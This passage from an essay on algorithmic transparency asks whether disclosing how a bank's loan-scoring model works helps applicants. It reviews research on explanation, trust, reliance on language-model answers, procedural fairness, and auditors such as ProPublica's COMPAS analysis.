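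## The objection that disclosure does not help its readers

A disclosure that is useless to competitors and cheats is still worth little if the people it is meant for can't use it. The bank must send or publish the information, and the applicant must read it, understand it, and be able to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the disclosure doesn't help the applicant.

The losses at each step also multiply. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and sends each a letter with reasons. Half of them read it, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those contest the decision, which makes 50 people. If 100 of the 1,000 files contain an error, and people with an error are no more likely than others to contest the decision, the bank corrects only five of the errors. In practice people with an error are probably more likely to complain, but many errors would still go uncorrected.

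### Seeing a system and understanding it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that people too readily assume they can understand and govern a system once they can see inside it. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which show how disclosure can fail to lead to understanding or control. An organisation can bury an important document under thousands of unimportant ones, so that nobody reads it. Someone who reads the code may still not understand how the system behaves. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, even engineers with full access couldn't pinpoint the problem. Readers who do understand a system may have no power over it, and if a bad practice continues after it is exposed, the public may only become more cynical.

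Ananny and Crawford instead propose looking across a system as well as inside it, at how the code, data, staff and institution work together. For the loan, this means asking where the record of missed payments came from, who can correct it, and what officers do with scores near the cutoff. Much of this is information about the decision procedure, so their argument isn't really against process transparency. They accept that access to code may be necessary but don't think it is enough.

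Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make a related criticism of individual rights. They argue that such rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person in privacy law, and that a right to an explanation risks becoming a "transparency fallacy", which gives people the illusion of a remedy. Consent to the use of personal data is a discouraging precedent. Websites ask for it constantly and most people agree without reading the policy, so a rule meant to give people control over their data mostly lets companies use it.

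The burden also falls unevenly. An applicant with a lawyer in the family can request the data, find the wrong entry and dispute it in writing. An applicant with two jobs may need the loan more but have no time to dispute the decision. People may also need information before they know what to ask for, since it is hard to complain that a model inferred your ethnicity if you don't know what it inferred. This is a strong argument against relying on individual rights alone, but a weak one for abolishing them, because that would take away the first applicant's remedy without helping the second.

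### Spotting a model's mistakes

Researchers have also tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the formula behind it, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The two-fact formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the prediction for nearly every apartment was the same in all versions.

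In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had evidently understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. They would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

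The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, an odd combination that the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

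In the third experiment, a thousand people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and this time seeing the formula didn't make them any worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who got no warning were again worse at correcting the price when they saw the formula, but for those who got one, the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

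The loan formula has a similar weakness. An applicant with no income, no debt and no missed payments scores exactly 50, which is enough for approval. An officer busy checking the points might approve the loan, but one who read the application first would probably ask how someone without an income planned to repay it. The bank could therefore have its officers form a view before they see the score, or flag unusual applications for them.

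Someone who studies the formula at leisure can find this weakness in a minute. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see how much their formula added for each bathroom. Their experiments are a reason not to show people a formula while they decide cases, but not a reason to withhold it from a tester or a regulator. The researchers also recruited ordinary people online and paid them at most $2.50. Loan officers might do better with practice.

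### When a language model explains its answer

Explanations in fluent prose may be riskier than formulas because they are easier to believe. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question, half of them wrongly. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with links to sources, and some with both.

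| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Participants also relied less on self-contradictory explanations. One of these put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

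Whether a persuasive explanation does harm depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, people who saw only an answer and an explanation got about 48 percent of the questions right, compared with 45 percent for an answer alone and 53 percent for an answer with sources. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted the same way, they would have got 72 percent right with an explanation and 63 percent without one. So explanations from an accurate model may help on average and still make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes, which would hurt applicants who were wrongly refused.

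Theta's explanations gave reasons why an answer might be true and weren't presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it, so the experiment doesn't show what effect faithful explanations would have. But in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

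### Trust, fairness and blame

Understanding how a system works doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust it or accept its decisions, so disclosure may not bring these benefits either. In an online experiment with 199 people, seeing the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm helped people understand it but didn't change their trust in its decisions.

The amount of information may matter. In 2016, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, reported an experiment with 103 students on an online course who had graded one another's essays. A program adjusted the grades to make up for harsh and lenient graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also got a short explanation of the adjustment, and some got the explanation and the original grades. Their average trust in the system, on a scale from 0 to 6, was:

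| | Grade only | Grade and explanation | Grade, explanation and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The short explanation raised trust among disappointed students, but the extra detail removed that gain. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades either confused them or drew their attention back to the bad result. The sample was small for six groups, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Only the students who saw the original grades could check what the program had done to them, and if it had treated them unfairly, distrust would have been the right reaction. A bank that took the result as a reason to say less would overlook this.

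The effect of transparency also depends on what people already believe about the system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency helped people who had no idea how a system worked, but those who already had a theory tended to fixate on the system's flaws and lose confidence.

The experiment on dividing goods suggested that control over the result does more for people's sense of fairness than an explanation of the rule. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups share snacks and drinks that they could keep. The participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's allocation three times: at the start, after seeing how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's preferences and results, and after a chance to discuss and change the allocation.

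The table had mixed effects. Some people were relieved to see that others had wanted the items they got, while some discovered that another person had come off much worse than them. Participants gave no separate rating after seeing only the rule, so the finding that explaining the rule didn't help rests on interviews. Control also always came last, and talking to one another may have helped.

Once people saw how their own preferences had led to the result, some of them blamed themselves or each other, rather than the algorithm, for a bad allocation. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads that they were refused because of two missed payments may feel ashamed of the payments and never ask why each one takes off 10 points.

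Disclosing a score can change how the person it describes behaves. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, warn that isolated transparency measures for algorithmic scores can have considerable side effects, including feedback loops. For example, someone who learns that lenders consider them a bad risk may see less point in paying on time, which would make the score accurate.

### Giving reasons instead of opening the proceedings

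Political scientists have discussed a similar problem in governments and parliaments. In 2009 Jane Mansbridge distinguished transparency in process, which lets the public watch representatives reach a decision, from transparency in rationale, which gives the public the reasons and the facts behind them. She uses "process" more narrowly than AI guidance does. For the loan rule, transparency in process would mean publishing the minutes of the meeting where the bank settled on 10 points for a missed payment. Transparency in rationale would mean explaining that past borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often, and giving the figures.

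Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht applied the distinction to AI in 2020. They argue that public bodies can justify decisions made with AI and so get people to see those decisions as legitimate, without the harm that full openness might do.

There is some evidence for this objection. In 2014 Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave people invented accounts of how schools made decisions. People were more willing to accept a decision made behind closed doors if the decision-makers carefully justified it afterwards. Open proceedings increased acceptance more than this only when the decision-makers came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. Aula and Erkkilä cite a 2023 experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen in which explanations increased citizens' trust in government algorithms more than access alone did.

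These experiments measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they should. The stated reasons can be false, so somebody still has to check them against the record. Transparency in rationale is therefore a good guide to what the bank should tell applicants, but it doesn't justify keeping the record from a regulator.

The other part of the argument is that people speak less freely when they know others are watching. A developer who suspects that the loan model is unfair to young people might leave this out of a document that journalists will read. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where most members of the interest-rate committee didn't know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. This came out in 1993, and the Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing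 to voice disagreement with the chairman after that.

But publicity also had a benefit. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the transcripts by computer in 2018 and found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared. By their measure of influence, the second effect was stronger. A committee of economists may not be much like a team of engineers, who might also worry that a written warning will be used in a lawsuit. Still, the loss of candour seems real, and delaying publication may not prevent it, since the committee members became more cautious even when publication was five years away.

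This is a reason to keep some minutes, drafts and internal warnings confidential, or to show them only to a regulator. It gives the bank no reason to withhold the scoring rule or the error rates, which don't depend on anyone speaking freely in a meeting.

### People who read for others

Most applicants will never study a model, but they may benefit if somebody else does. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were later charged with new crimes. Among those who were not, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a higher risk. The company that developed COMPAS disputed the analysis, arguing that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. The journalists found the pattern without the formula by comparing scores with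 outcomes, which no defendant could have done with only their own score.

Readers like these can also use the few complaints people make to help those who did not complain. Of the bank's 1,000 refused applicants, 50 contested the decision, and five of those had an error in their file. A consumer organisation that saw all 50 complaints might notice that the five errors came from the same credit agency and get the other 95 faulty files corrected. Edwards and Veale want more agencies to act for users in this way, alongside impact assessments and judicial review.

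Readers need money and skill to use disclosed information. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, and publishing information doesn't create one. In *Challenges of Implementing AI With "Democratic Values"*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) cites an Idaho law that opens all records on certain criminal justice algorithms to public inspection, auditing and testing. There were few signs that civil society groups in the state had the resources to use it. O'Shaughnessy compares publishing technical details without such support to releasing an aircraft's blueprints and expecting travellers to judge whether it is fit to fly.

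The reply therefore depends on funding for the people who read the disclosures. O'Shaughnessy suggests more money and technical staff for regulators, consumer protection agencies and civil rights offices. A legislature that requires banks to publish error rates also needs to pay people to read them, which is the more expensive part.

### Testing a disclosure before requiring it

Lawmakers can also test in advance whether people can use a disclosure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this with its new mortgage forms. In its study of 858 people, published in 2013, those who used the new forms did 29 percent better on questions about the loans than those who used the old ones. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend testing designs on users instead of trusting intuition, as do Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

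A regulator could test two versions of a bank's refusal letter on several hundred volunteers, giving each person one letter and an invented applicant's bank statements. In each version, some letters would refuse the applicant for missing two payments that the statements show were made on time, and the rest would be correct. The better version is the one that leads people to contest more of the wrong refusals without contesting more of the right ones.

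Asking the volunteers which letter they preferred would be a poor substitute. When Kim and colleagues had people rate how well Theta justified its answers, explanations without sources scored 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. The volunteers should also include people with little experience of banks, who are most likely to struggle with the letter.

Volunteers will read a letter because the regulator is paying them to, but many refused applicants may throw it away. Once banks start using the letter, the regulator should therefore count how many people contest a refusal and how many of them succeed. If hardly anyone does, it could require the bank to send the applicant's data with every refusal, or to check the files before refusing anyone.
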